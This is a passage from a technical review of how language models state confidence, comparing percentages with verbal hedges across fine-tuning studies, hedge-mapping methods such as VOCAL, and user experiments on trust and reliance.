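Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not in the study's registered plan. For 85% of them, the ten answers were either all right or all wrong. The model now gave a confidence of 5% or 95% on all but 8 of 1,000 test questions, and its AUROC rose to 0.774. When the labels were shuffled among the questions, the AUROC was 0.501. Answers marked 95% were right 77% of the time, and those marked 5% were right 22% of the time. Replacing 95% with 77% and 5% with 22% would remove nearly all of the calibration error without changing the AUROC.

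Ordinary fine-tuning encourages this all-or-nothing behavior. Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and 60% of them have a confidence label of 95% while the other 40% have a label of 5%. The model learns those proportions. If it always outputs the most probable number, it will output 95% every time, although the average label is 59%. Averaging the model's possible outputs, weighted by their probability, as Lin and colleagues did with GPT-3, would give 59%.

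Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably spread the numbers out either. Wang and colleagues show why with the gradient for one confidence value. If the model chooses value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, that value earns an expected reward of $u_i$, and the average reward is $J$, then the update to the score that determines $\pi_i$ is proportional to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model can say 30% or 95%. With a Brier reward, the average reward is −0.21 for saying 30% and −0.63 for saying 95%. If the model says 30% one time in five, the formula gives a training signal of 0.068 toward 30%. If it says 30% one time in a thousand, the signal is 0.0004, about 160 times smaller, so training barely reinforces the better number.

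Wang and colleagues observed the same problem in training. With three reinforcement learning methods, Qwen3-8B's ECE fell from about 0.25 to 0.08–0.14, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The model lowered its average confidence without learning which answers deserved less confidence.

Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by first fine-tuning on balanced labels, as in their comparison of formats. Without balancing, 61% of the labels would have been exactly 0 or 1. The balanced set had 349 examples for each of 100 values, and training on it roughly doubled the number of different confidence values the model tried per question during reinforcement learning. A drawback of balancing is that the model no longer sees how common each confidence level is. Fine-tuning alone lowered the model's AUROC on non-mathematical questions from 0.657 to 0.612, but reinforcement learning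 then raised it to 0.713.

### How many levels to train

More distinct numbers don't always carry more information. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on labels from ten sampled answers, which allow only 11 levels of agreement. They converted each level to its measured accuracy and added a little random noise so that the model wouldn't memorize a few values.

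On TriviaQA, the model trained with noise used 81 different confidence values, and the one trained without it used 12. Averaged over the tests, AUROC was 0.76 with noise and 0.77 without, and ECE was 0.04 with noise and 0.05 without. The extra values didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones, so a user who saw 83% on one answer and 86% on another would have little reason to prefer the second.

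Two studies varied the number of levels in the confidence scale. Li and colleagues used their Brier loss to train Llama 3.1 8B with two formats, whole percentages and a scale from 0 to 9. Percentages did slightly better, with an ECE of 0.041 against 0.061 and an AUROC of 0.738 against 0.725, but Li and colleagues used the scale from 0 to 9 for their other two models.

In the other study, Wang and colleagues found that steps of 0.01 did at least as well as steps of 0.05. Steps of 0.05 give 21 levels, as many as the scale from 0 to 20, so the advantage that Dai and Wang found for 21 levels didn't carry over to this trained model. That would make sense if the advantage came from breaking the habit of giving round numbers, which the balanced training had already done.

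Developers can also consider how precise their labels are. The standard error of a label based on $n$ sampled answers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the true rate. For a rate of 70%, it is 14 percentage points with ten samples and 6 with 50. Getting it down to one point would take 2,100 samples per question. A model can average out some of this noise over many similar questions, so its estimates may be finer than any single label. But ten samples per question give little support for the difference between 70% and 71%, and rounding to 21 levels adds only about 0.0002 to the Brier score on average.

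The levels can be unevenly spaced. Hager and colleagues used five equal intervals but mention adaptive ones as an alternative. If most labels lie above 90%, equal intervals put nearly all the training examples into the top level. Intervals that each contain a similar number of examples would divide that range more finely and balance the training data.

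## Percentages and hedges from the same prompted models

Language models can already state their confidence when prompted, before they are fine-tuned to do so. Several studies have prompted the same models for both percentages and hedges, which shows how well each format works without this training.

### A human table and a fitted table in 2023

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of percentages and hedges from the same models in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They wanted a substitute for token probabilities, which are well calibrated after pretraining but often not after the training on human feedback that turns a model into a chatbot. They prompted five models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, for percentages and, separately, for a hedge from a fixed list.

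They scored the hedges in two ways. The first used the probabilities that people attach to each phrase. The second used the model's accuracy when it gave that phrase. They measured this accuracy on some questions and scored the hedges on others, so that no answer affected the value used to score it.

Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than token probabilities, and percentages did about as well as hedges or better. The models tested are long out of date, but later studies still use both kinds of table.

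### A score for whole sentences

Models often hedge in ways that no list of phrases covers, such as "If memory serves, Ken Noda would have been 20." For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues therefore collected human ratings of complete sentences. GPT-5, Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote answers to 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, from high confidence to refusal. Five people rated each of 10,000 sentences from 0 to 100.

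Many of the raters were careless, and some gave 100 to a plain refusal. Tao and colleagues identified workers who consistently rated refusals as 0, and calculated the mean and standard deviation of their ratings at each level. They then discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from the mean for its level. Only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings remained, and 1,622 sentences still had the three ratings needed for the final test set.

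This filter probably removed much honest disagreement along with the careless ratings. If ratings follow a normal curve, about a third of the careful ones also lie more than one standard deviation from the mean. The filter also used the level that GPT-5 or Gemini had aimed for when writing each sentence, so no sentence could end up with a rating far from that level. The final scores therefore partly reflect the intended levels. They are also weak evidence about confident answers, because only 64 of the 1,622 sentences came from the highest level.

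Tao and colleagues trained a small language model on these ratings to predict a sentence's score. Its typical error on the test set was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when they asked it for a score. Some of that advantage comes from training on ratings that had passed through the same filter as the test ratings. The small model was also much faster, scoring a set of answers in 1.3 seconds, while GPT-5 took about ten minutes.

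### Nine models in both formats

Tao and colleagues used this mapper to compare hedges with percentages. They first asked questions in the ordinary way, then told the models to hedge when unsure, and separately asked for a numeric confidence. The table gives results for nine models on SimpleQA, the hard set of factual questions. The hedges in it come from the prompt that told models to hedge.

| Model | ECE, hedges | ECE, percentages | AUROC, hedges | AUROC, percentages |
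|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

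Hedges had the lower ECE for six of the nine models, and their average ECE was 0.43, against 0.56 for percentages. This is weak evidence that the models chose their hedges better, because any format that produces low confidence values tends to get a lower ECE on SimpleQA. GPT-5 mini, for example, gets only about 20% of the questions right. A model with that accuracy would have an ECE of 0.70 if it always stated 90%, and 0.30 if it always used a hedge that the mapper scores at 50%.

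AUROC doesn't have this problem, and on average it was nearly the same for the two formats (0.67 for hedges and 0.68 for percentages), but the formats gave very different results for some individual models. GPT-5's percentages separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while its hedges barely did. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the reverse, with percentages that were no better than chance. A developer therefore can't judge from one format alone how well a model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

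Tao and colleagues counted refusals as zero confidence when they calculated AUROC but left them out of ECE, which complicates the comparison. Telling a model to hedge may also make it refuse more often. If Claude refused mostly on questions it would have got wrong, some of its 0.82 AUROC comes from refusals rather than from its choice of hedges.

Without an instruction to hedge, the nine models' average AUROC was only 0.57. The models had information about their likely errors that their answers left out unless the prompt called for hedges. Letting GPT-5 reason for about 1,000 tokens before answering also improved its hedges, as reasoning had improved numeric confidence in earlier work.

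On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-120b had higher ECE with hedges than with percentages. On two easier question sets, both models had lower ECE and lower AUROC with hedges. For GPT-5 mini on Natural Questions, ECE was 0.21 with hedges and 0.32 with percentages, and AUROC was 0.60 with hedges and 0.74 with percentages. In that case, the hedges were closer to the right level on average but less useful for deciding which answers to trust.

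### Fine-tuning Qwen to hedge unprompted

Users rarely tell a chatbot to hedge, so Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to do it by default. They sampled ten answers to each of 200 SimpleQA questions and assigned each question one of five confidence levels based on how much its answers differed in meaning. For each question, they used 40 sentences from their collection that expressed the assigned level as training targets, 8,000 in all.

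| Qwen3-8B | ECE, SimpleQA | AUROC, SimpleQA | ECE, Natural Questions | AUROC, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary prompt | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Untrained, asked to hedge | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Untrained, percentages | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Trained to hedge | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

Compared with the ordinary prompt, training improved both scores on both sets of questions. On SimpleQA, however, asking the untrained model to hedge worked better than training. The large gain was on Natural Questions, although all the training questions came from SimpleQA.

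The training sentences may explain the weak result on SimpleQA. The models that wrote them were given the correct answer and instructed to express it with different levels of confidence. So Qwen's label described its own answers, but the sentence it learned to write contained an answer it might never have given. Chaudhry et al. and Eikema et al. avoided this mismatch by adding hedges to each model's own answers.

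The experiment didn't include a version of Qwen trained on percentages, so it can't show which format is easier to teach. The mapper may also have given the trained model an advantage, because both were trained on hedged sentences written by the same four large models.

### Fitting a value to each hedge

In *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked what a model's hedges mean when the model itself is the standard. They began with a table of human values for 115 phrases, which they call uncertainty markers. They built the table from four earlier publications, including the work of Lichtenstein and Newman and of Vogel and colleagues. Where a study gave a range, they used the midpoint, and where it used a seven-point confidence scale, they rescaled it to run from 0 to 1.

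Combining studies with different methods produced some odd results. "Absolutely certain" and "almost certain" both have a value of 0.92, below plain "certain" at 0.96. "Don't know" is at 0.43, close to "possible" at 0.46. The number of ratings also varies, from 27 for "high chance" to 2,663 for "possible".

Duan and colleagues then introduced VOCAL, a method that replaces the human values with values fitted to the model's answers. If an answer $y$ contains $N_y$ markers and marker $i$ has value $c_i$, the confidence of the answer is their average:

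$$\hat{c}_y = \frac{1}{N_y}\sum_{i=1}^{N_y} c_i$$

With $z$ as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, VOCAL looks for the values that minimize the average over answers of

$$-z\log \hat{c}_y - (1-z)\log(1-\hat{c}_y)$$

Suppose that every answer contains one marker and that a share $a$ of the answers with "very likely" are right. The average loss for that marker is $-a\log c - (1-a)\log(1-c)$, which is lowest when $c = a$. In this simple case, VOCAL assigns each marker a value equal to the accuracy of the answers that contain it, much like the fitted table of 2023.

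When answers contain several markers, each marker's value is harder to estimate. If a model always writes "I think" and "very likely" together, and 60% of those answers are right, values of 0.6 and 0.6 fit perfectly, but so do 0.9 and 0.3. VOCAL can determine which pair is better only from answers that use the phrases separately.

### Where "I think" ranks above "very likely"

The fitted values for GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, differed sharply from the human ones.

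| Phrase | Human table | Fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Sure | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The fitted value for "very likely" probably does not mean that GPT-4o was right only 36% of the time when it used the phrase. Every fitted value for GPT-4o on SciQ is a multiple of 1/31, to three decimal places (11/31 is 0.355 and 22/31 is 0.710), and those for GPT-3.5 on the same questions are all multiples of 1/25. If the values were accuracies, they would not all be multiples of the same fraction, because each model would have used different phrases different numbers of times.

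The pattern would arise if Duan and colleagues had rounded the raw values and then rescaled them so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. They describe rescaling their scores this way before one of their calibration tests. If they did the same here, 0.36 is the position of "very likely" between GPT-4o's least and most reliable phrases, and the gap from the human value of 0.85 can't be interpreted directly. The order of the phrases would still be informative, since people put "very likely" well above "I think".

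The prompt may have contributed to the strange order. It listed the markers and told the model to include some in its answer, so the model had to insert one even when it had no uncertainty to express. When asked how to bring on a sneeze, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the same correct answer in five ordinary samples. With the hedging prompt, it wrote that it was "not completely confident" before giving that answer again.

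Fitted values ranked answers better than human values did. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's AUROC rose from 0.41 with the human table to about 0.60 with VOCAL. An AUROC of 0.41 is worse than random, and reversing the order would have given 0.59, so most of that gain amounts to learning that hedges people rate as more confident went with worse answers. On SciQ, VOCAL reached 0.70 for GPT-4o and 0.72 for Qwen2.5 72B. Duan and colleagues compared VOCAL with token probabilities and repeated sampling but not with stated percentages.

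### Rare hedges and smoothing

A phrase that appears in only one answer gets a value near 1 if the answer is right and near 0 if it is wrong. Duan and colleagues used 300 questions from each dataset for fitting, and GPT-4o's table for SciQ has 23 phrases, so many of them probably appeared only a few times. In one test, increasing the training answers from 100 to 500 raised AUROC from about 0.52 to 0.60.

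To steady the values of rare phrases, VOCAL adds a penalty when similar phrases have different values:

$$\gamma\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}(c_i-c_j)^2$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the similarity of phrases $i$ and $j$, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to let a phrase with little evidence draw on the values of similar phrases. If "virtually certain" appears only once, in a wrong answer, its value can stay above 0 because of the value of "almost certain".

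The similarity measure is a poor guide to meaning, however. It divides the number of three-letter sequences that two phrases share by the number found in either (assuming the paper's "3-grams" are letters, as they must be for single words). "Likely" and "unlikely" share four of six sequences, for a similarity of 0.67. "Likely" and "very likely" have a similarity of 0.44, and "likely" and "probable" share no sequences, so theirs is 0. The penalty therefore pulls "likely" towards its opposite more strongly than towards its synonym. A similarity measure based on human ratings would avoid this.

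The best setting for $\gamma$ was 0.005, which is too weak to have much effect either way. In GPT-3.5's answers to medical exam questions, "likely" had a fitted value of 0.997 and "highly likely" had 0.008. The penalty for the difference between them is about 0.002, while guessing 50% on every answer gives a main loss of 0.69. Most values in that table are close to 0 or 1, as we would expect from sparse data.

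### Fitted values on new questions

A fitted table is useful only if a hedge keeps its value on questions outside the set used for fitting. The values for GPT-3.5 suggest that a hedge may not. "Not completely confident" had a value of 0.76 on science questions and 0.003 on medical ones, although a few answers could cause a change that large.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this with more data. They defined a marker's confidence as the accuracy of the answers that contain it. For example, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers to one set of yes-or-no questions and was right in 20 of them, so the marker's confidence was 65%. They measured these values on the training questions of each of seven datasets, then applied them to test questions from the same dataset and from the other six. They also asked each model to state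 its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The table gives the ECE.

| Model | Hedges, same dataset | Hedges, other datasets | Percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.101 | 0.160 | 0.227 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.106 | 0.248 | 0.245 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.079 | 0.236 | 0.218 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.077 | 0.204 | 0.180 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.048 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.077 | 0.172 | 0.128 |
| GPT-4o | 0.086 | 0.118 | 0.076 |

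On the same dataset, hedges beat percentages for every model except GPT-4o. This comparison favors hedges, because Liu, Zong and colleagues set the value of each hedge from known answers but used the percentages as the models wrote them. Even a model that said "probably" every time would do well, since the value of "probably" would be set to the model's accuracy on that dataset. A fair comparison would also correct the percentages using the training questions.

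On other datasets, the average ECE for hedges rose from 0.082 to 0.177, slightly above the 0.166 for percentages. The confidence values of hedges varied with the difficulty of the questions, because a model uses much the same hedges on harder questions but is wrong more often. For a typical hedge, the correlation between its confidence value on a dataset and the model's overall accuracy there was 0.76.

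The order of the hedges also changed. The rankings of a model's hedges on two datasets had an average correlation of only 0.21, and the best model reached 0.37. This is a more serious fault than shifting values. If accuracy fell by 20 points for every hedge on harder questions, a developer could still use the strongest hedges to pick out the best answers, but not if the order changed too.

Rare hedges explain only part of the instability. Liu, Zong and colleagues estimated a margin of error of about 23 percentage points for a hedge that appears 10 times and about 5 points for one that appears 200 times. When they kept only hedges that appeared at least 100 times, the average rank correlation was still only 0.21. More accurate models had steadier hedges, but this is a loose trend across only seven models.

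They also criticized the models because very few markers had a confidence below 10%. This is partly because the questions offered two to five options. On a yes-or-no question, a guess is right half the time, so a marker with 10% accuracy would mean that the model usually knew the answer and gave the opposite one.

Duan and colleagues found more consistency across models than Liu, Zong and colleagues found across datasets. Values fitted to one model's answers gave AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.72 when applied to another's. All of those tests used the same dataset, SciQ, though, so only the model changed.

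### Language models as readers of hedges

Many evaluations ask a language model what probability a hedged sentence conveys. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether models interpret hedges as people do. They gave 94 people and ten models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the speaker thought the statement was. Neither the people nor the models could know whether the statements were true, so they had to rely on the hedge.

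The best models interpreted hedges much as the average person did. Across 14 hedges, Gemini's average answer differed from the human average by 4 points and GPT-4's by 5, compared with 9 for a typical person. Seven of the ten models agreed with the population better than individual people did. However, the models' answers varied much less than people's, so one of these models can stand in for an average reader but not for a range of readers.

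Belem and colleagues then used statements that are plainly true or false. The speaker's belief still depended only on the hedge, but the models gave higher numbers when the statement was true. On 400 science statements, the difference was 6 to 17 points for nine of the ten models. People showed a much smaller effect.

This bias can make a model's hedging look better than it is. Suppose a model begins every answer with "It is likely that". The hedge gives no information about which answers are right, so the AUROC should be 0.5. But if the judge recognizes all the wrong answers and rates them at 68%, while rating the right ones at 75%, the AUROC becomes 1. No judge is that reliable, but recognizing only some of the wrong answers still raises the score, and newer judges recognize more of them.

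The problem could affect any study in which a judge sees the answer, including the work on ConfTuner, where GPT-4o read Llama's hedges. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues avoided it in LACIE by removing the answer before the listener read the response. The mapper of Tao and colleagues is also less susceptible, because such a small model has learned few facts.

### Confidence that ignores the answer

Stated confidence can also depend on the question and not on the answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 models, including asking the model how sure it is. They compared estimates across different wordings of the prompt and across answers with the same meaning, where a good estimate should stay the same. They also compared estimates across answers with different meanings, where a good estimate should usually change.

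Most of the methods gave steady confidence when the prompt changed or the answer was reworded. They were much worse at giving different confidence to answers that disagreed. That is a problem for a user who gets 1869 on one try and 1871 on the next, both with "90%" attached.

The usual scores can miss this fault. Xia and colleagues simulated questions whose chance of a right answer, $p$, was spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an estimator that always stated $p$ without looking at the answer. Its expected Brier score is

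$$\int_0^1 p(1-p)\,dp = \frac{1}{6}$$

or about 0.17. Its ECE was about 0.01 and its AUROC 0.83, which would be an excellent result in most of the comparisons above. Yet it gave every answer to a question the same confidence. A model fine-tuned on one label per question could learn to do exactly this in either format. Labels for individual answers, like those that Gemini learned from, at least give it a reason to do otherwise.

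### Words, refusals and scores inside one model

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, studied how Qwen3-4B produces three expressions of doubt. They used 450 short stories about, for example, a pencil in a red, white or blue box. The clues were enough to show where the pencil was in 150 stories but not in the other 300, where the model should have expressed doubt.

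The model could express uncertainty by completing "The pencil" with "might be" instead of "is", by saying "I don't know", or by giving a score below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. In the unsettled stories, it wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when completing the sentence, 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when giving a score.

The prompts account for some of this difference. In the numeric version, the model was asked how confident it was about the answer and wrote its score before answering. If the clues leave two boxes possible, a model could be fully confident that the right answer is "It can't be determined" and sensibly give a 5, which counts as an error.

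Mazzaccara and colleagues also examined the model's features, internal components separated out by an interpretability tool that respond to particular kinds of input. They found a small group of features that pushed the model towards "might" and "could", but no comparable group that pushed it towards "is". The model seems to express certainty by default, and doubt only when the uncertainty features are active enough to override that default.

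They tested this by strengthening the 20 most important uncertainty features threefold in cases where the model had wrongly sounded certain.

| Expression | Errors tested | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

Suppressing the same features had the opposite effect, cutting the share of correctly hedged answers from 99% to 0%. Hedging words and refusals therefore rely on some of the same features in this model. The scores barely changed, partly because the model gave the digit 5 an average probability of 0.95 in those cases. Mazzaccara and colleagues had also chosen the features for their effect on words like "might", so a weaker effect on digits is unsurprising.

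This result seems to conflict with ConfTuner, where training on percentages also improved the hedges. Both results can hold if the model uses the same confidence estimate for both formats but turns it into text separately for each. Strengthening features for "might" would then affect only the wording. This result comes from one small model without reasoning, so larger models may not work this way.

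### Refitting the table or retraining the model

When a model's hedges don't match its accuracy, a developer can change either the table that maps hedges to percentages or the model. Suppose a model says "very likely" on answers that are right 60% of the time. The human table of Duan and colleagues lists "very likely" as 85% and "better than even" as 58%.

| | Model writes | Program records | Reader understands | Answers right |
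|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | very likely | 85% | 85% | 60% |
| Table refitted to the model | very likely | 60% | 85% | 60% |
| Model retrained to the human table | better than even | 58% | 58% | 60% |

Refitting brings the calibration error to zero for a program that uses the table. That is enough if the program only decides which answers to withhold or send to a person for checking. Refitting needs no access to the model's weights, and VOCAL does it with a few hundred answers. But it doesn't change the text that people read, so a reader without the table still overestimates the chance that the answer is correct by 25 points.

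Retraining can help that reader because it changes the text itself, and so can software that edits the answer before the user sees it. Wang, Lam and colleagues, for example, correct a speaker's choice of phrases instead of the numbers behind them. A program can easily replace "85%" with "60%", but replacing a hedge is harder because the new phrase has to fit the sentence.

The fitted value is still useful for retraining because it measures how often the model is right when it uses a phrase. The developer can use a fitted value of 60% as the confidence label and look up the hedge that people associate with it. These labels are only as good as the original hedges are at separating right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5's hedges on SimpleQA had an AUROC of 0.53, so a model would learn almost nothing from labels derived from them. Its percentages had an AUROC of 0.72 and would be a better source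 of labels, even for a model that is meant to hedge.

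## How users respond to percentages, labels and hedges

Retraining a model so that its hedges mean what people expect is useful only if people respond to the hedges. Researchers measure that response by trust (how willing people say they are to believe or use a system), reliance (whether they go along with its answer), and decision accuracy (whether they end up with the right answer themselves). A format can lower trust and still make decisions more accurate.

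In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) compared percentages with labels and other ways of showing confidence. They interviewed eight AI users in March 2025, surveyed 1,000 in May and ran an experiment with 5,151 in June, all in the United States.

### What "85% confident" can mean

The eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects. Some mock-ups labelled the chatbot's confidence as high or low, and others gave it as 85% or 30%. Most interviewees preferred percentages, which they found more exact. One said that "high confidence" would be enough for a simple question but that a percentage would feel safer for a question about health. Others found percentages vague because they couldn't see how the chatbot had arrived at them.

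The interviewees also had different ideas of what the percentage measured. The right-hand column gives the conclusion a user could draw from each reading.

| Reading of "85% confident" | What a user could conclude |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | About 15 in 100 such answers are wrong |
| The share of the answer that is right | Most of it is right, but some details are wrong |
| Agreement with the source | The answer mostly follows its source, which may itself be wrong |
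| Proof of checking | The chatbot has already verified the answer, so there is no need to check |

The last reading is the most dangerous because it gives people a reason not to check. Several people switched between readings during a single interview, so even a precise number can be ambiguous. Readers disagree about which probability a speaker means by "likely", whereas with "85% confident" they know the number but not what it is a percentage of. The eight interviews show that these readings exist, but eight is too few to estimate how common they are.

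Warren and colleagues suggest explaining to users what a confidence score represents, though they did not test an explanation. A developer who writes training answers could include one in the answers themselves, such as "There is about an 85% chance that this date is right." This wording rules out most other readings of the score and is only a few words longer than "Confidence: 85%".

In the survey, 79% of people said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for games and role-play. But asking the chatbot for a confidence level was among the least common ways of checking an answer. A model that states its confidence only when asked would therefore help few of them, which is a reason to train it to state its confidence unasked, whether as a percentage or a hedge.

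### Six versions of one screenshot

In the experiment, each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the versions of the answer were wrong. The wrong drug answer, for instance, gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. The answer appeared in one of six ways:

| Condition | What people saw with the answer |
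|---|---|
| No indicator | Nothing |
| Label | High or low confidence, in small text below the answer |
| Bubble | High or low confidence, in a more prominent chat bubble |
| Percentage | 85% or 30% |
| Sources alone | Icons of the sources |
| Sources with wording | Icons, plus a confident or doubtful sentence in the answer |

Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence at random, so a wrong answer was as likely as a right one to come with high confidence. People rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right and asked about trust again.

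Before the reveal, users trusted the chatbot least when it showed percentages and most when it showed labels. The difference was small, with a Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings) of 0.13. If the ratings follow normal curves, a random person who saw a label would trust the chatbot more than a random person who saw a percentage about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Users also trusted the chatbot more when it showed sources alone than when it showed percentages ($d$ = 0.16). Neither percentages nor labels changed trust significantly compared with showing no indicator.

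Users may have trusted the labels more than the percentages because of the particular numbers tested, 85% and 30%. Someone who takes "high" to mean 95% and "low" to mean 40% would reasonably trust both labels more than those numbers. A test with 95% and 40% might have found no difference. Lower trust was also reasonable in this experiment, since half the answers were wrong.

A better test of a format is whether people respond to the difference between high and low confidence. Across the four formats that expressed confidence, high confidence raised perceived accuracy only from 3.62 to 3.77, a $d$ of about 0.17. Format had no significant effect on this rating and did not interact significantly with confidence level, so the change from 30% to 85% did not clearly move people more than the change from "low" to "high". People who took the percentages at face value should have rated the 85% answer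 as much more accurate than the 30% one.

The setting probably weakened the effect of the confidence indicator. People saw a single static screenshot and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to think about the confidence. But whether an answer was right also had little effect on their judgment. They rated right answers 3.78 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63, a difference about as large as the one the random confidence indicator made.

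Layout mattered about as much as the choice between words and numbers. The bubble contained the same information as the label, but people who saw the bubble had a worse overall impression of the chatbot ($d$ = 0.13). A developer comparing two formats in a real product would have to keep the visual design the same.

Once people learned whether the answer was right, trust no longer differed significantly between formats, and correctness had a very large effect on trust ($d$ = 1.94). This is unsurprising, because someone who knows whether an answer is right no longer needs a confidence statement. Users of a real chatbot often don't find out, so the result doesn't show that the format is unimportant in daily use.

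Average trust fell by 0.57 points after the reveal among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious indicators may be preferable. But high confidence had also led to more favorable first ratings, so some of the larger fall may reflect a higher starting point. A model that understated its confidence would also be poorly calibrated.

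### First-person hedges and medical questions

People in Warren's experiment only gave ratings. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured trust, reliance and decision accuracy. In September 2023 they asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few could answer from memory. Participants could use any resources, including web searches. Most also saw answers the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot, half right and half wrong.

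One group saw the AI answers without hedges. For a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that". A third group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", and a fourth had no AI answers. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong. The table gives estimated percentages.

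| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9 | 74.8 | 77.6 | 58.4 |
| Right answer | 63.9 | 72.8 | 67.9 | 74.2 |
| Right answer when the AI was right | 88.5 | 90.2 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 33.0 | 47.8 | 40.1 | 64.7 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised people's accuracy by about nine points. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Although people made better decisions with first-person hedges, their willingness to use the system fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Warren's participants' low trust in percentages is therefore not, by itself, a reason to avoid percentages.

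Random hedges helped partly because they made people more careful in general. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, the group with first-person hedges answered 43.6% of questions correctly, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. Impersonal hedges had no such effect on unhedged answers (32.8%). When the AI was wrong and did hedge, the first-person group answered 52.0% correctly. These figures come from an exploratory analysis and have large margins of error.

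The spillover also conflicts with *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, where people seemed slightly more willing to accept a hedging model's unflagged errors. The difference may depend on how much people learn about the hedges. Kim's participants saw only eight answers and had little chance to learn whether a missing hedge meant anything.

The group without AI did best because the AI was wrong half the time, far more often than a current model would be on many questions. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people behaved as in the last two rows of the table, they would answer about 86% of questions correctly with an AI that didn't hedge, 88% with one that used first-person hedges and 77% without AI. Hedges would still help, but much less, and people would do better with the AI than without it.

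Microsoft's design guidance cites work by Kim and colleagues to support a pattern whose examples include "I'm not sure, but it seems…" and "I am 60% confident that…". The percentage might work as well, since it is also in the first person, but Kim and colleagues did not test percentages. The guidance sensibly advises developers to test such wording with their own users.

### From the model's estimate to the reader's belief

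Random hedges can make people cautious without showing them which answers deserve caution. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of a model's confidence its answers convey to readers. In the main experiments, 301 people each read the model's answers to 40 questions, most with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Because these estimates measure belief, the researchers could calculate ECE and AUROC for the readers as they would for a model.

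Readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones using the models' ordinary explanations, though the models' internal probabilities separated them much better. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues then had the models rewrite their explanations to begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". In the table, "matched hedges" are hedges whose strength followed the model's internal probability.

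| Model | Measure | Readers, ordinary explanation | Readers, matched hedges | Model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.104 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.589 | 0.694 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2 | ECE | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.154 |
| PaLM 2 | AUROC | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.746 |
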